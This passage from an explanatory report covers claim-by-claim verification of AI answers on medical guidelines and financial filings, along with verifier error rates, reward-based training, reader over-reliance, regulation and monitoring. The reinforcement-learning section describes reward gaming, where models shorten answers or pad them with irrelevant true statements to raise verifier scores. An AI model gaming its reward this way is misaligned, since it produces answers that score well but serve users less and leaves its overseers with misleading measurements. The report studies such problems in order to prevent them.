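3. The verifier compares each claim with the passages found. It judges the threshold of 130 refuted, the threshold of 150 supported, and the claim about second drugs unverifiable.
4. A model rewrites the refuted claim, using the verifier's explanation, and leaves the rest alone. The threshold becomes 140.
5. The system splits and checks the new version. It repeats the cycle until the verifier refutes nothing or the system reaches a set number of rounds.

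FActScore and SAFE split answers in much the same way, but only to score them.

Developers also have to decide what to do with unverifiable claims. The doctor may read an invented statistic if the claim about second drugs stays in, but a system that deletes every unverifiable claim will also delete true and useful ones.

### A test on heart guidelines

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) tested the procedure on 160 questions about four European heart guidelines published between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 100 describe a patient and 60 ask for facts such as thresholds. A practising internist reviewed and approved all the questions.

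GPT-5.4 wrote each answer from memory, in six or seven sentences. Its prompt prohibited hedging, because a verifier can miss errors that are worded vaguely. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, split the answers into claims and judged each one against five retrieved passages. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the refuted claims, in up to three rounds.

The team compared four retrieval settings. The first used large passages, such as whole tables, and the second used smaller ones, such as single recommendations. The third and fourth also used the smaller passages, but the third searched only the right guideline and the fourth searched only the right section of it. The team ran each setting three times, producing 1,920 final answers in total.

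Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, had already applied the procedure to cancer guidelines, with clinicians reviewing a sample of the output. Masimov's team went further and audited by hand all 606 claims that the verifier refuted in the first round:

| What the audit found | Claims | Share |
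|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicted the guideline | 284 | 47% |
| The claim agreed with the guideline, and the verifier was wrong | 235 | 39% |
| Another source supported the claim, and the guideline did not directly contradict it | 50 | 8% |
| The claim followed a different edition of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

The paper counts only the first group as real errors. That group made up 44.7% to 50.6% of the flags, depending on the retrieval setting, so an evaluator who trusted the verifier would have reported about twice as many errors as the verifier really found. A hospital would probably want to catch claims from an old edition too, and counting those raises the overall share of flags that are errors from 47% to 53%.

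Searching only the right section gave the best precision, but the differences between settings are small enough to be due to chance. That setting also relied on knowing which section each question came from. A hospital's system would have to work out the section from the doctor's question or ask the doctor.

Many of the 606 flags concern the same claim in different settings or runs. Counting each error once, the audit found 59 real errors. Of these, 25 were wrong numbers, such as a shifted threshold, and 14 were mistakes in the strength or direction of a recommendation, such as changing "should be considered" to "is recommended". Only six were citations of the guideline for something it doesn't contain.

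A single run caught between 36% and 41% of the 59 errors, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. Some of that increase comes from the writing rather than the checking, because each run appears to have started with a newly written answer, and an error that GPT-5.4 made in only one run could be caught only in that run. To measure how much repeated checks help, an evaluator would have to run the verifier several times on the same draft.

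Both percentages also leave out any error that every check missed, because the audit covered only flagged claims.

### The missing errors in the headline figure

Masimov and colleagues conclude that the procedure reduces hallucinated content "by roughly an order of magnitude", from 284 flagged errors to 32 faulty final answers. But this compares a count of claims with a count of answers. The 32 answers, 1.7% of the total, contain 49 wrong claims, so errors fell by 83%, from 284 claims to 49.

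The 49 errors are also only the ones that the verifier was still refuting when the procedure stopped. Neither figure includes errors that the verifier accepted.

A separate blind review gives some idea of how many errors the verifier accepted. A second model, GPT-5.4, rejudged 300 accepted claims and disputed 11 of them. The internist then reviewed all 11, along with 89 of the other 289, without seeing either model's verdict. Three of the 11 disputed claims were wrong, and so were two of the 89. Weighting the two groups by their size gives

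miss rate = (11/300) × (3/11) + (289/300) × (2/89) = 1.0% + 2.2% = 3.2%

The verifier accepted 14,274 claims in all, so it probably missed about 452 errors. The 95% confidence interval is very wide, from 95 to 963, because the estimate rests on five errors. Adding the missed errors changes the result considerably:

| | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that the verifier flagged | 284 | 49 |
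| Errors that it accepted (estimate) | 452 | 452 |
| Total | 736 | 501 |

By this calculation, the procedure removed about a third of all errors, though the reduction could be from 19% to 62% because the number of missed errors is uncertain. The table assumes that rewriting left in place the errors the verifier accepted, but it may have removed a few by accident or added others that the verifier then accepted.

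The 1.7% figure for faulty answers also leaves out the 452 missed errors. If each of them were in a different answer, they would affect 24% of the answers. The share is lower if some answers contain several, but it is probably still far above 1.7%.

All five errors found in the blind review were close to the correct answer. One answer gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute, where the guideline gives 170. According to Masimov and colleagues, a program would have caught four of the five by comparing the numbers and the strength of recommendations in each claim with those in the retrieved passages.

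The procedure also left statements about the individual patient unchecked. It automatically labelled them unverifiable, because a general guideline can't confirm them. This makes sense for a patient's age or test results, but the label also covers inferences such as "this patient qualifies for surgery", which may be the statement a doctor acts on.

### How rewriting adds errors

Rewriting introduced 17 of the 49 known errors in the final answers, or 35%. Suppose the hospital's draft correctly gives 140 as the threshold, but the search returns only the passage about patients over 80, which gives 150. The verifier wrongly refutes the claim, and the rewriting model may then give 150 as the threshold for everyone.

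In the audit, the verifier wrongly refuted 75 distinct claims that agreed with the guideline. Rewriting turned 15 of them into errors and weakened another 17. Of the 59 real errors, rewriting fully corrected 38, narrowed 8 to more defensible claims, and made 4 wrong in a new way.

An answer can also pass the final check because the rewriting model has made a claim too vague for the verifier to refute. A pass therefore means only that the verifier found no errors.

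A failed final check is more useful, because an operator can withhold the answer or send it to a person. Between 1.2% and 3.8% of final answers, depending on the retrieval setting, still contained a refuted claim. Holding these back would have stopped all 32 answers with known errors, though it would also have delayed some correct ones. It would not have caught errors that the verifier had accepted.

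Other medical tests also suggest that recognising a false claim is the hard part. *MedFact* (2025) is a Chinese test in which models compare medical claims with evidence and choose one of five verdicts. GPT-4o was right 67.5% of the time and people 88.9%. GPT-4o scored an F1 of 83 on supported claims but only 45 on refuted ones, compared with 96 and 84 for people. Newer models may have narrowed this gap.

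*VERGE* (2026) describes a similar system that looks for symptoms of early-onset bowel cancer in clinical notes. Its verifier usually flagged claims because they quoted real text from the notes that didn't support them. Invented quotations were less common. A program that only checks whether the quoted words appear in the notes would have missed most of these errors.

### Recalculating financial figures

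A verifier that only compares claims with passages has trouble with calculated figures. If an answer gives a manufacturer's operating margin as 12.5%, but the filing lists operating income and revenue without the margin, the verifier may find no passage to compare the figure with.

*FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) deals with this by sorting claims into six types and checking each type differently. The types are numbers, dates and periods, facts about a person or company, comparisons, references to regulations, and calculated figures. For a calculated figure, the system picks one of 47 formulas, finds the inputs in the filing's tables and does the calculation itself. For the manufacturer, it would get 12.0% and reject the 12.5%.

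The system allows a difference of 0.5% for rounding. If that means half a percent of the margin, it accepts anything from 11.94% to 12.06%. If it means half a percentage point, the wrong answer of 12.5% would just pass. Anyone building such a check needs to specify which it means.

FinGround then rewrites claims that the evidence contradicts or doesn't cover, and cites the table cell for each figure. The results below are for FinQA, a set of questions about company earnings reports. The GPT-4o baseline reasons step by step but has no separate check:

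| System | Unsupported claims | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its original retrieval | 18.6% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o with FinGround's retrieval | 11.3% | 75.8% |
| FinGround | 3.6% | 75.1% |

The first and last rows differ in retrieval as well as checking, so Guo and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the same retrieval as FinGround. With retrieval held equal, checking and rewriting reduced unsupported claims by 68%, from 11.3% to 3.6%.

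However, the share of correct answers was 0.7 points lower with FinGround, a difference well within the margin of error. On this test, the check made no measurable difference for an investor who wants one figure from a filing. It is more valuable for a written analysis, where every statement needs a source.

The grading may also favour FinGround. GPT-4o labelled the training examples for FinGround's verifier and also split the answers for grading. If GPT-4o gave the final verdicts too, the 3.6% would leave out errors that both it and the verifier tend to miss.

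FinGround is weakest on figures that are almost right, such as revenue of $4.1 billion instead of $4.2 billion. In a small test of 50 claims, its verifier caught only 71.4% of wrong values that were within 5% of the true one.

FinGround's rewriting also introduced errors, in 4.1% of 300 rewritten claims. In one example, it changed an answer's figure for a margin improvement from 3.2 percentage points to 1.2, but the correct figure was 1.1. Among answers with three or more rewritten claims, 14.3% gained a new error. The system now rewrites such answers from scratch, which may help, but the test was too small to be sure.

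The main tests used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o and American filings in English, so the results may not apply to newer models or other filings.

### Tests of error detectors

Some researchers test the verifier alone. They give it a document, a question and an answer, and ask whether the document supports the answer.

Ji, Seyler and colleagues (2025) built PHANTOM, the best-known test of this kind for company filings. They started with short passages, each paired with a faithful or hallucinated answer, and had people validate examples. They then surrounded the passages with more text from real filings, up to about 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and placed the evidence at the beginning, middle or end. Models without special training did poorly on the long versions, and training on PHANTOM's examples helped.

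The blog post *PHANTOM (NeurIPS 2025)*, by the software marketer Thrift (2026), gives some of the scores. A 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 reached an F1 of 0.88, while a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did little better than guessing. A company that wants a small, cheap verifier will therefore probably need to train it first.

Answer length also helps identify hallucinations in PHANTOM, regardless of what the filings say. *Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) compared 15,443 pairs of answers and found that the hallucinated ones averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35. About three-quarters of the hallucinated answers have at least 55 words and about three-quarters of the faithful ones have at most 55, so a program that flagged every answer longer than 55 words would be right about 75% of the time without using the filings. A model trained on these examples may learn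 to use length in the same way.

Chen and colleagues then had a model write nine kinds of false answer to 454 questions about filings, and tested which ones a detector missed. The detector missed 5% of false statements about regulation, 7% of wrong numbers and 11% of wrong dates or periods, but 38% of reasoning errors and 47% of false answers written in PHANTOM's original style. An overall score would not show these differences. Answers that differed more from the correct one were generally harder to catch, perhaps because they had no single altered detail for the detector to find.

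Dividing the task into two steps, first deciding whether an answer was false and then naming the type of error, raised the detector's accuracy from 80.2% to 95.6%. But 3,654 of the 4,086 test answers were false, so flagging every answer would have scored 89%. The two-step detector's instructions also include comparing each answer with the correct one, which wouldn't be available to a working system. Even with that comparison, the detector named the right type of error only 56% of the time. Cho and colleagues found that detectors had similar trouble identifying types of error in Korean financial conversations.

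**Adding unreliable evidence.** Many systems give the verifier short facts that another model has extracted from a document, such as a company's name, a measure, a value and a year. *FinReflectKG* (Kumar, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested whether this helps, using 755 questions and answers about annual filings from 57 large American companies. Reviewers judged 513 answers supported and 242 hallucinated. The study ran each hallucination detector once with the text alone and once with extracted facts added, some of them wrong.

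The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely a detector's verdicts match the reviewers'. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Detector | Text only | With extracted facts | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B as judge | 0.505 | 0.205 | 59% |
| GPT-OSS-120B as judge | 0.493 | 0.159 | 68% |
| Vectara's trained classifier | 0.435 | 0.242 | 44% |
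| LettuceDetect, which marks unsupported phrases | 0.343 | 0.054 | 84% |
| Similarity of Qwen vectors | 0.317 | 0.288 | 9% |

Adding the extracted facts corrected 20 of the Qwen judge's verdicts and made 93 correct ones wrong. The most common problem was a fact attached to the wrong period. The vector method's score hardly changed and was the highest once the facts were added, but the method was a weak detector with or without them.

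The damage barely shows in F1 scores. The Qwen judge's F1 fell from 0.863 to 0.818, and even a program that labeled every answer "supported" would score 0.809.

The size of the drop may be specific to this test. The model wrote its answers from the same extracted facts that the verifier used, so a wrong fact could produce a wrong answer and then seem to confirm it. Only one reviewer labelled each answer, and an incorrect extracted fact could itself lead to a hallucination label. Still, a wrong fact can seem to confirm a wrong answer in any system that both writes and checks answers from extracted data, so it is safer to give the verifier the original table or paragraph.

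### Training a model on the verdicts

Developers can also use claim checks during training, so that the model makes fewer errors in its first draft. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, a program gives each one a score called a reward, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Yin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification*, trained two 8-billion-parameter models this way, with a method they call RLFKV. A larger model splits each answer into facts with four parts: the company or other entity, the measure, the value and the date. It then checks each fact against the retrieved documents. The reward for faithfulness is

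*r* = e^(−*η* × min(*errors*, *γ*))

where *η* sets how quickly the reward falls with each error and *γ* is the number of errors after which it stops falling.

If this were the only reward, a model could score well by giving very short answers. With *η* = 0.5, a 12-fact answer with one error gets 0.61, while an answer with a single correct fact gets 1. Yin and colleagues therefore add a second reward, which is 1 if the answer contains at least as many facts as the untrained model's answer and 0 otherwise. If the untrained model's answer has 12 facts, the average of the two rewards is 0.80 for the long answer and 0.50 for the short one.

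With both rewards, Qwen3-8B's faithfulness score rose from 86.5 to 89.5 on a public set of questions about stocks, and from 90.2 to 93.3 on a set from the researchers' company, Ant Group. GPT-4o gave each answer 100 points if fully correct, 60 if partly correct and 0 if it had serious errors, so these scores are not percentages of correct claims.

The team also trained the models without the second reward. Qwen3-8B's answers then fell from an average of 13.4 facts to 12.0 on the public set, but rose from 10.8 to 11.2 on Ant Group's set. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. Removing the reward can therefore reduce the number of facts in answers, but not on every kind of question.

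Omitted dates made up 55% of the errors that remained after training on Ant Group's dataset. A correct profit figure can easily mislead an investor if its date is missing.

Rewarding the number of facts can cause the opposite problem. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a model rewarded for accuracy and detail learned to pad its answers with true but less relevant statements. Its answers won only 37% of comparisons against those the model gave before this training. With rewards for accuracy and relevance, the model won 54%, and its share of accurate claims was 23 percentage points higher than before training.

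*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a stricter design that rewards accuracy only if the documents support every claim in the answer. Yin and colleagues tried a similar all-or-nothing reward, and it led to lower faithfulness scores than their graded one. An all-or-nothing reward gives the same score to an answer with one error as to an answer with ten, so the model has less to learn from.

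The quality of the verifier matters even more in training, because a model may learn to avoid any statement the verifier rejects, including correct ones. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes a medical version of this training that uses two judges and retrieves evidence from authoritative databases, which should reduce this risk. Measuring the result also requires an independent grader. *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (Pandya, 2026) reports that training on cited examples reduced hallucinations to 0.0% in some small English and Hindi models. That figure comes only from an automatic measure, and the paper recommends human evaluation.

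### Setting up the checks

A model that checks its own draft may repeat the mistake it made when writing, so it makes sense to use a different model to verify the draft. Using two verifiers can also reduce false alarms. In the heart-guideline study, GPT-5.4 rechecked all 606 flagged claims and again refuted 383. If the system had rewritten only claims that both models refuted, 61% of its rewrites would have addressed real errors, up from 47%. The number of correct claims at risk from a verifier's mistake would have fallen from 235 to 113, but the system would have left 50 of the 284 real errors in place.

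GPT-5.4 had also written the answers, and both models come from OpenAI, so they may miss the same errors. A verifier from another company would be a better test. An operator should also retest the verifier whenever the model that writes the answers changes. FinGround's verifier scored an F1 of 91 on GPT-4o's answers but 88 on those of Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Checking the same draft several times should catch more errors but will also produce more false alarms. Agreement between checks helps to separate the two. In the heart-guideline study, 56% of the claims flagged under all four retrieval settings were real errors, compared with 26% of those flagged under only one. A system could rewrite a claim automatically if most checks refute it, and ask a person to review it if only one does.

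**Human review.** Reviewers' time is best spent on claims that the verifiers disagree about. The internist found errors in 27% of the accepted claims that the second model disputed, and in about 2% of the rest. But after weighting for how the claims were sampled, the disputed claims contain only about a third of the missed errors (1.0 of the 3.2 percentage points), so the operator would still need to check a random sample of the undisputed claims to estimate how many errors remain. Masimov and colleagues suggest that two verifiers together could catch most of the remaining errors, since the second model had refuted three of the five errors found in the blind review and called a fourth unverifiable. Those five overrepresent disputed claims, because the review included every disputed claim and only some of the others.

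The computing would cost about 10 cents per answer. Each answer in the heart-guideline study cost about 1.7 cents, so three runs would cost about 5 cents. The second verifier cost about 0.7 cents per claim, or roughly another 5 cents for the seven or eight accepted claims in a typical answer. FinGround cut its cost from 4.7 cents per question to 0.3 by replacing GPT-4o with a small trained verifier. With that change, 95% of questions took at most 3.8 seconds, down from 8.2.

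Human review costs much more. At the rate in the heart-guideline study, the second model would flag about one accepted claim for every four answers. If a doctor earning $90 an hour spent two minutes on each flagged claim, the review would add about 80 cents per answer. A hospital might pay that for every answer about doses and review only a sample of the others.

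## Deciding whether a system is fit for patients, clinicians and investors

A hospital system gives 50,000 answers a month, and 1.5% of them contain a material error, meaning one that could change what the reader does. That makes 750 wrong answers. If readers catch 40% of them, 450 go unnoticed:

uncaught errors = answers × error rate × (1 − share caught) = 50,000 × 0.015 × 0.60 = 450

Whether 450 errors are acceptable depends on how much harm they do and what the readers would have used instead. The operator also has to know how far to trust each input to that figure, and the share of errors caught is usually the least certain.

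### From an error rate to expected harm

Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Change to the example | Uncaught errors a month |
|---|---|
| None | 450 |
| Error rate of 0.75% | 225 |
| Error rate of 3% | 900 |
| Readers catch 80% | 150 |
| Readers catch 10% | 675 |
| 100,000 answers | 900 |

The error rate comes from a test, so it has a margin of error. If the hospital found six errors in 400 answers, the 95% confidence interval around its 1.5% is about 0.7% to 3.2%. The number of uncaught errors could then be from about 200 to 970.

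A change to the system can affect both the error rate and the share of errors that readers catch. Suppose that without citations, 3% of 50,000 answers contain errors and wary readers catch 60% of them, leaving 600 uncaught. If adding retrieval and citations halves the error rate and readers catch 40% of the errors, 450 go uncaught. But if the citations reassure readers so much that they catch only 10%, 675 go uncaught, and the more accurate system does more damage than the old one.

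An uncaught error does harm only if someone acts on it. If readers act on one in five of the 450 uncaught errors, and one in ten of those actions injures a patient, the hospital should expect nine injuries a month. If an investment service has the same number of uncaught errors, and users act on one in five and lose an average of $500 each time, the expected loss is $45,000 a month. This average can hide a rare but very large loss, such as one caused by a wrong figure in a takeover valuation.

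The hospital should repeat the calculation for each level of severity, because readers catch some errors more often than others. A pharmacist will probably notice a dose that is ten times too high, but may miss one that is a third too high and still dangerous.

### What people would otherwise use

If the same readers would otherwise search the web, get a materially wrong answer 4% of the time and catch half of those errors, they would miss 1,000 errors a month, and using the system would reduce that number by 550. If they would otherwise open the hospital's guideline, misread it 0.5% of the time and catch 40% of their mistakes, they would miss 150 a month, and using the system would increase that number by 300.

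Some of the 50,000 questions would go unasked without the system. Leaving them out would bias the comparison against the system, because going without advice is also risky. In the NOHARM study, a hypothetical system that recommended nothing did worse than every real one.

Whether AI compares well with clinical staff can depend on the product. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* measures how often nurses and two chatbots agreed with physicians about how urgently some 1,500 patients needed care. The nurses agreed on 53.1% of patients, ChatGPT 4o on 76.1% and Grok 3 on 47.0%. Both models are old, and the physicians' judgements, used here as the standard, can be wrong too. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji argues that clinicians still have the advantage in real-world triage. A hospital can settle the question for its own patients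 by giving the system and its staff the same questions and having graders mark the answers without knowing which came from the system.

### How often readers check citations

For patients, the 40% in the example is probably too high. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, ran a randomised experiment with 303 people in March 2024. Participants asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, they saw zero, one or five citations. The citations were either web pages that a search had found for that answer or random pages from other participants' questions.

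Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. They trusted random citations less than relevant ones. According to the study's abstract, even random citations raised trust, but the paper gives little evidence for this. Its main text directly compares random citations with none only for answers whose citations participants had checked. Trust averaged 7.55 for those answers with random citations and 7.73 for answers without citations, which was not a significant difference. Random citations may still raise trust among people who don't check them.

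Participants rarely checked the citations, looking at them for just under 10% of the answers that had any (193 of 1,976). Checking meant only moving the mouse over a number to see the web address, which can reveal that a page is on the wrong subject but not that it fails to support the claim. Participants who checked also trusted the answers less, but checking may not have lowered their trust, since people who already doubted an answer were probably more likely to check it.

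In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to use nine chatbots and judge the accuracy of the answers. Even ChatGPT's references, which got the most attention, had a click rate of only about 12% and a hover rate of about 22%. The students were still mostly satisfied with the answers. The study is very small, but people who aren't asked to judge accuracy would probably check even less. In a survey about a workplace human resources tool, reported in *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026), 52% of respondents said they never or rarely clicked the sources.

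If patients checked 10% of answers, always spotted an error when they did, and had no other way to notice one, 675 errors would go uncaught each month. To bring that down to 450, the hospital would need to cut the error rate to 1%. A system that is acceptable for doctors may therefore be too inaccurate for patients, even if both groups ask the same questions.

### Whether experts overrule wrong advice

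Clinicians can also use their own knowledge to catch errors, but they often fail to. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Usual share of correct ratings | Share correct when the suggestion was wrong |
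|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If readers in the hospital example caught errors at the same rates as the least and most experienced groups, they would miss about 600 and 410 errors, respectively. These rates are only a rough guide to text answers, since a mammogram has no cited source to open. The mammogram suggestions were also wrong far more often than a good question-answering system's answers, and readers who see an error only once in 67 answers may be even less alert.

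*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, who were far more likely to make an accurate decision with correct AI advice but were less accurate with wrong advice than with none. The review adds that showing the reasons for a recommendation doesn't reliably help, and can increase trust in a wrong one. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions sharply reduced the gain. Less experienced users may benefit most from a system but also be the least able to catch its mistakes.

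None of these experiments shows how often financial analysts overrule wrong figures. An analyst can check a number against a filing in a minute or two, but may miss the error if the wrong number also appears in the filing, one column over from the right one.

An operator can measure its own staff's catch rate by planting real errors from earlier tests among correct answers in a training exercise and counting how many the staff report. If they catch 24 of 60, the rate is 40%, with a confidence interval from about 29% to 53%. In the hospital example, that interval would mean between about 355 and 535 uncaught errors. The true number may be higher, because staff who know they are in an exercise will probably be more careful than usual.

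### Evaluations of products in use

Buyers will find it hard to get an error rate for OpenEvidence, the search tool for clinicians. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), OpenEvidence did better than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In an analysis limited to OpenEvidence users, it scored 33.8 for accuracy and 40.6 for how easily readers could verify its answers, while all three general models scored below zero on both. These scores rank the tools but don't give the share of answers that contain an error. Regular users of a product may also recognise and prefer its style.

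This ranking conflicts with the HealthBench comparison, in which general models beat OpenEvidence. Before relying on either result, a hospital should check who funded it and whether its authors have ties to any of the companies.

*Promise or Precaution* covers a wider range of countries. Eleven clinicians in six countries, including Kenya, Uruguay and Oman, asked OpenEvidence about ten common conditions. They rated about 88% of the answers "completely" or "almost entirely" accurate, and answers to US-based searches matched management guidelines more closely. The clinicians also wrote the paper, so the ratings were not independent. An answer rated "almost entirely" accurate could still contain a dangerous dose.

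Some facts about OpenEvidence come only from the company. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) cites a press release in which the company reports 1 million consultations with verified doctors in a single day in March 2026. If that figure is right, even one materially wrong answer in 1,000 would mean 1,000 wrong answers a day. A product review titled *OpenEvidence* shows that information about the model's training data also comes from the company.

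OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its consumer health service, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They presented each case under 16 conditions, for example by including or leaving out a relative who played down the symptoms, and collected 960 responses.

The service recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but told some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. When friends or family played down the symptoms, the service's odds of changing its recommendation in borderline cases rose almost twelvefold, and most changes were towards less urgent care.

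The 52% is a share of emergencies in a deliberately difficult test, so it isn't comparable with the rates of 2% to 17.2% in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review of other triage tools. Those rates are shares of the assessments in each study, many of which were not emergencies. The ChatGPT Health test also didn't examine citations, and a service could cite an accurate page about diabetes and still send the patient to the wrong place for care.

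The finance tests described earlier mostly cover models and research systems, not the finished products that banks and brokers sell. The main exception is the Korean service's own field test. A bank that receives an accuracy figure from a vendor should ask for the underlying answers and regrade a sample of them.

### What regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Its guidance of January 29, 2026, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains when software that supports medical decisions is not a device. The software must meet four criteria from US law:

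1. It doesn't process or analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

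The hospital's blood pressure system could meet all four criteria for the exemption if doctors are its only users and it shows which edition of the guideline an answer comes from. If the hospital opened it to patients, the system would be a device, because the exemption covers only software for professionals. The FDA applies its existing digital health policies to patient software, and under some of them it chooses not to enforce the device rules.

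The system would also fail the fourth criterion if doctors used it for time-critical decisions, since they would have no time to review the basis for its answers. The FDA has not explained exactly when a decision counts as time-critical, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe their data and validation results in plain language, identify sources by date or version, and flag missing patient information. Grounding answers in citations helps with much of this. But the criterion is whether a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation, and people who can open a source often don't. The FDA recognises the risk of over-reliance, which it calls automation bias, and says some developers may need to run usability tests. Still, a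 system could probably meet the criterion even if its users rarely opened a source.

None of the four criteria includes a maximum error rate, and the FDA's recommendations are not binding.

The FDA is considering a fuller approach to generative AI. It asked for comments by October 19, 2026 on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is not guidance and sets no requirements. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) outlines the paper's ideas. The agency would judge risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output are. Developers would run benchmark tests before release and then confirm the results in clinical conditions. After release, they might have to repeat the benchmarks and have clinicians review a sample of outputs.

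Lenz objects that the paper doesn't explain how a developer should choose the criteria for an acceptable result. A numerical error limit would fill this gap, and the FDA is itself asking for advice on sample sizes and which outcomes to measure.

*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the paper drew hundreds of comments. Groups representing health care providers want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). MedTech Dive reports that no medical device now on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, so a hospital can't rely on the FDA to have checked such a product's accuracy.

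The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees US brokerage firms and applies its existing rules to generative AI, including Rule 3110, which requires each firm to have a reasonably designed system for supervising its business. In *GenAI*, FINRA warns that hallucinations, such as a misread rule or incorrect market data, can affect decisions. It suggests that firms test accuracy, store prompts and outputs, record which model version they used and when, and have people check the outputs regularly. It gives no numerical error limit. Banks, insurers and firms in other countries have other regulators, whose rules may differ.

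The EU AI Act's accuracy rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI medical devices that need an outside assessment under EU device law, and systems that triage emergency patients, assess people's creditworthiness or price their life and health insurance. A tool that only looks up figures in company filings would not normally be included. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions, but it doesn't set a number. The European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules in November 2025, so operators need to check which dates now apply.

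### Releasing and monitoring a system

Without an official limit, operators have to set their own and show that the system meets it.

**The test should draw on real questions.** A hospital can collect these through shadow deployment, in which the system answers staff's questions but nobody sees the answers. A random sample of 600 might include only a dozen questions about doses, so the hospital should add more of those. It should also add some questions that its documents can't answer.

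The results must then be weighted by how often each kind of question comes up in real use. Suppose the system gets 12 of 200 dose questions wrong and 6 of 600 others. The raw error rate is 2.25%, but if dose questions make up 2% of real use, users will see a rate of 0.02 × 6% + 0.98 × 1%, or 1.1%. An investment service would need extra test questions about the latest filings and restated results.

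**Evaluators should set a severity threshold before looking at the results.** The hospital might accept no more than one uncaught severe error a month. If the system gives 50,000 answers a month and 40% of severe errors are caught, that allows one severe error in 30,000 answers. Showing that the rate is this low would take about 90,000 test answers without a severe error, which is more than any hospital is likely to grade.

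A more practical solution is to limit what the system does alone. If nearly all severe errors concern doses, and 1,000 of the monthly questions are about doses, a pharmacist could approve each of those answers. If the pharmacist catches 95% of severe errors, the hospital could accept a severe error rate of 2% in the drafts, because only about one severe error a month would get through. A test of about 150 dose answers with no errors would support that limit. If the pharmacist catches only half, the limit falls to 0.2% and the test needs about 1,500 answers. The hospital should therefore measure the pharmacist's catch rate before relying on it.

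**Experts should review a random sample of answers every month.** Complaints are a poor substitute, because users report only the errors they notice. The sample has to be large enough to reveal a change in the error rate. At an error rate of 1.5%, reviewers would find about three errors in 200 answers. If the hospital investigates whenever they find seven or more, it will rarely raise a false alarm, but it will miss a doubling of the error rate about 60% of the time.

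A monthly review of 1,000 answers, with an alarm at 23 errors, would detect a doubling of the error rate about 92% of the time. At two minutes per answer and $90 an hour, the review would cost $3,000 a month, or 6 cents for each answer the system gives.

A grading model can check far more answers than human reviewers can. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a model's grades came close to physicians' assessments of responses to patients' questions about surgery. According to the paper, such judges may be less reliable on safety-sensitive questions. The hospital could use one to pick out extra answers for review, while keeping the random sample to estimate the error rate.

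The operator should retest the system after every change to the model, prompt, search settings or documents. It should run the old and new versions on the same questions and keep the old one available in case the new one does worse. *OpenEvidence*, an article on medical students' use of the tool of the same name, notes that identical prompts can produce different wording or sources, so the operator also needs to run each version more than once.

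When the source documents change, the most useful test questions are those whose answers should change too. If a new guideline lowers the blood pressure threshold from 140 to 130, the hospital should check that the system now answers 130 and cites the new edition. An investment service has to do the same each quarter, when new filings make last quarter's correct answers out of date.

To trace an error, the operator needs to log the passages and document versions behind each answer, as well as the prompts, outputs and model versions that FINRA mentions. If a reviewer finds a wrong dose, the hospital can then search the log for other answers that used the same passage and contact the doctors who received them. The operator should also decide before release who has the authority to switch the system off and which errors require a shutdown.
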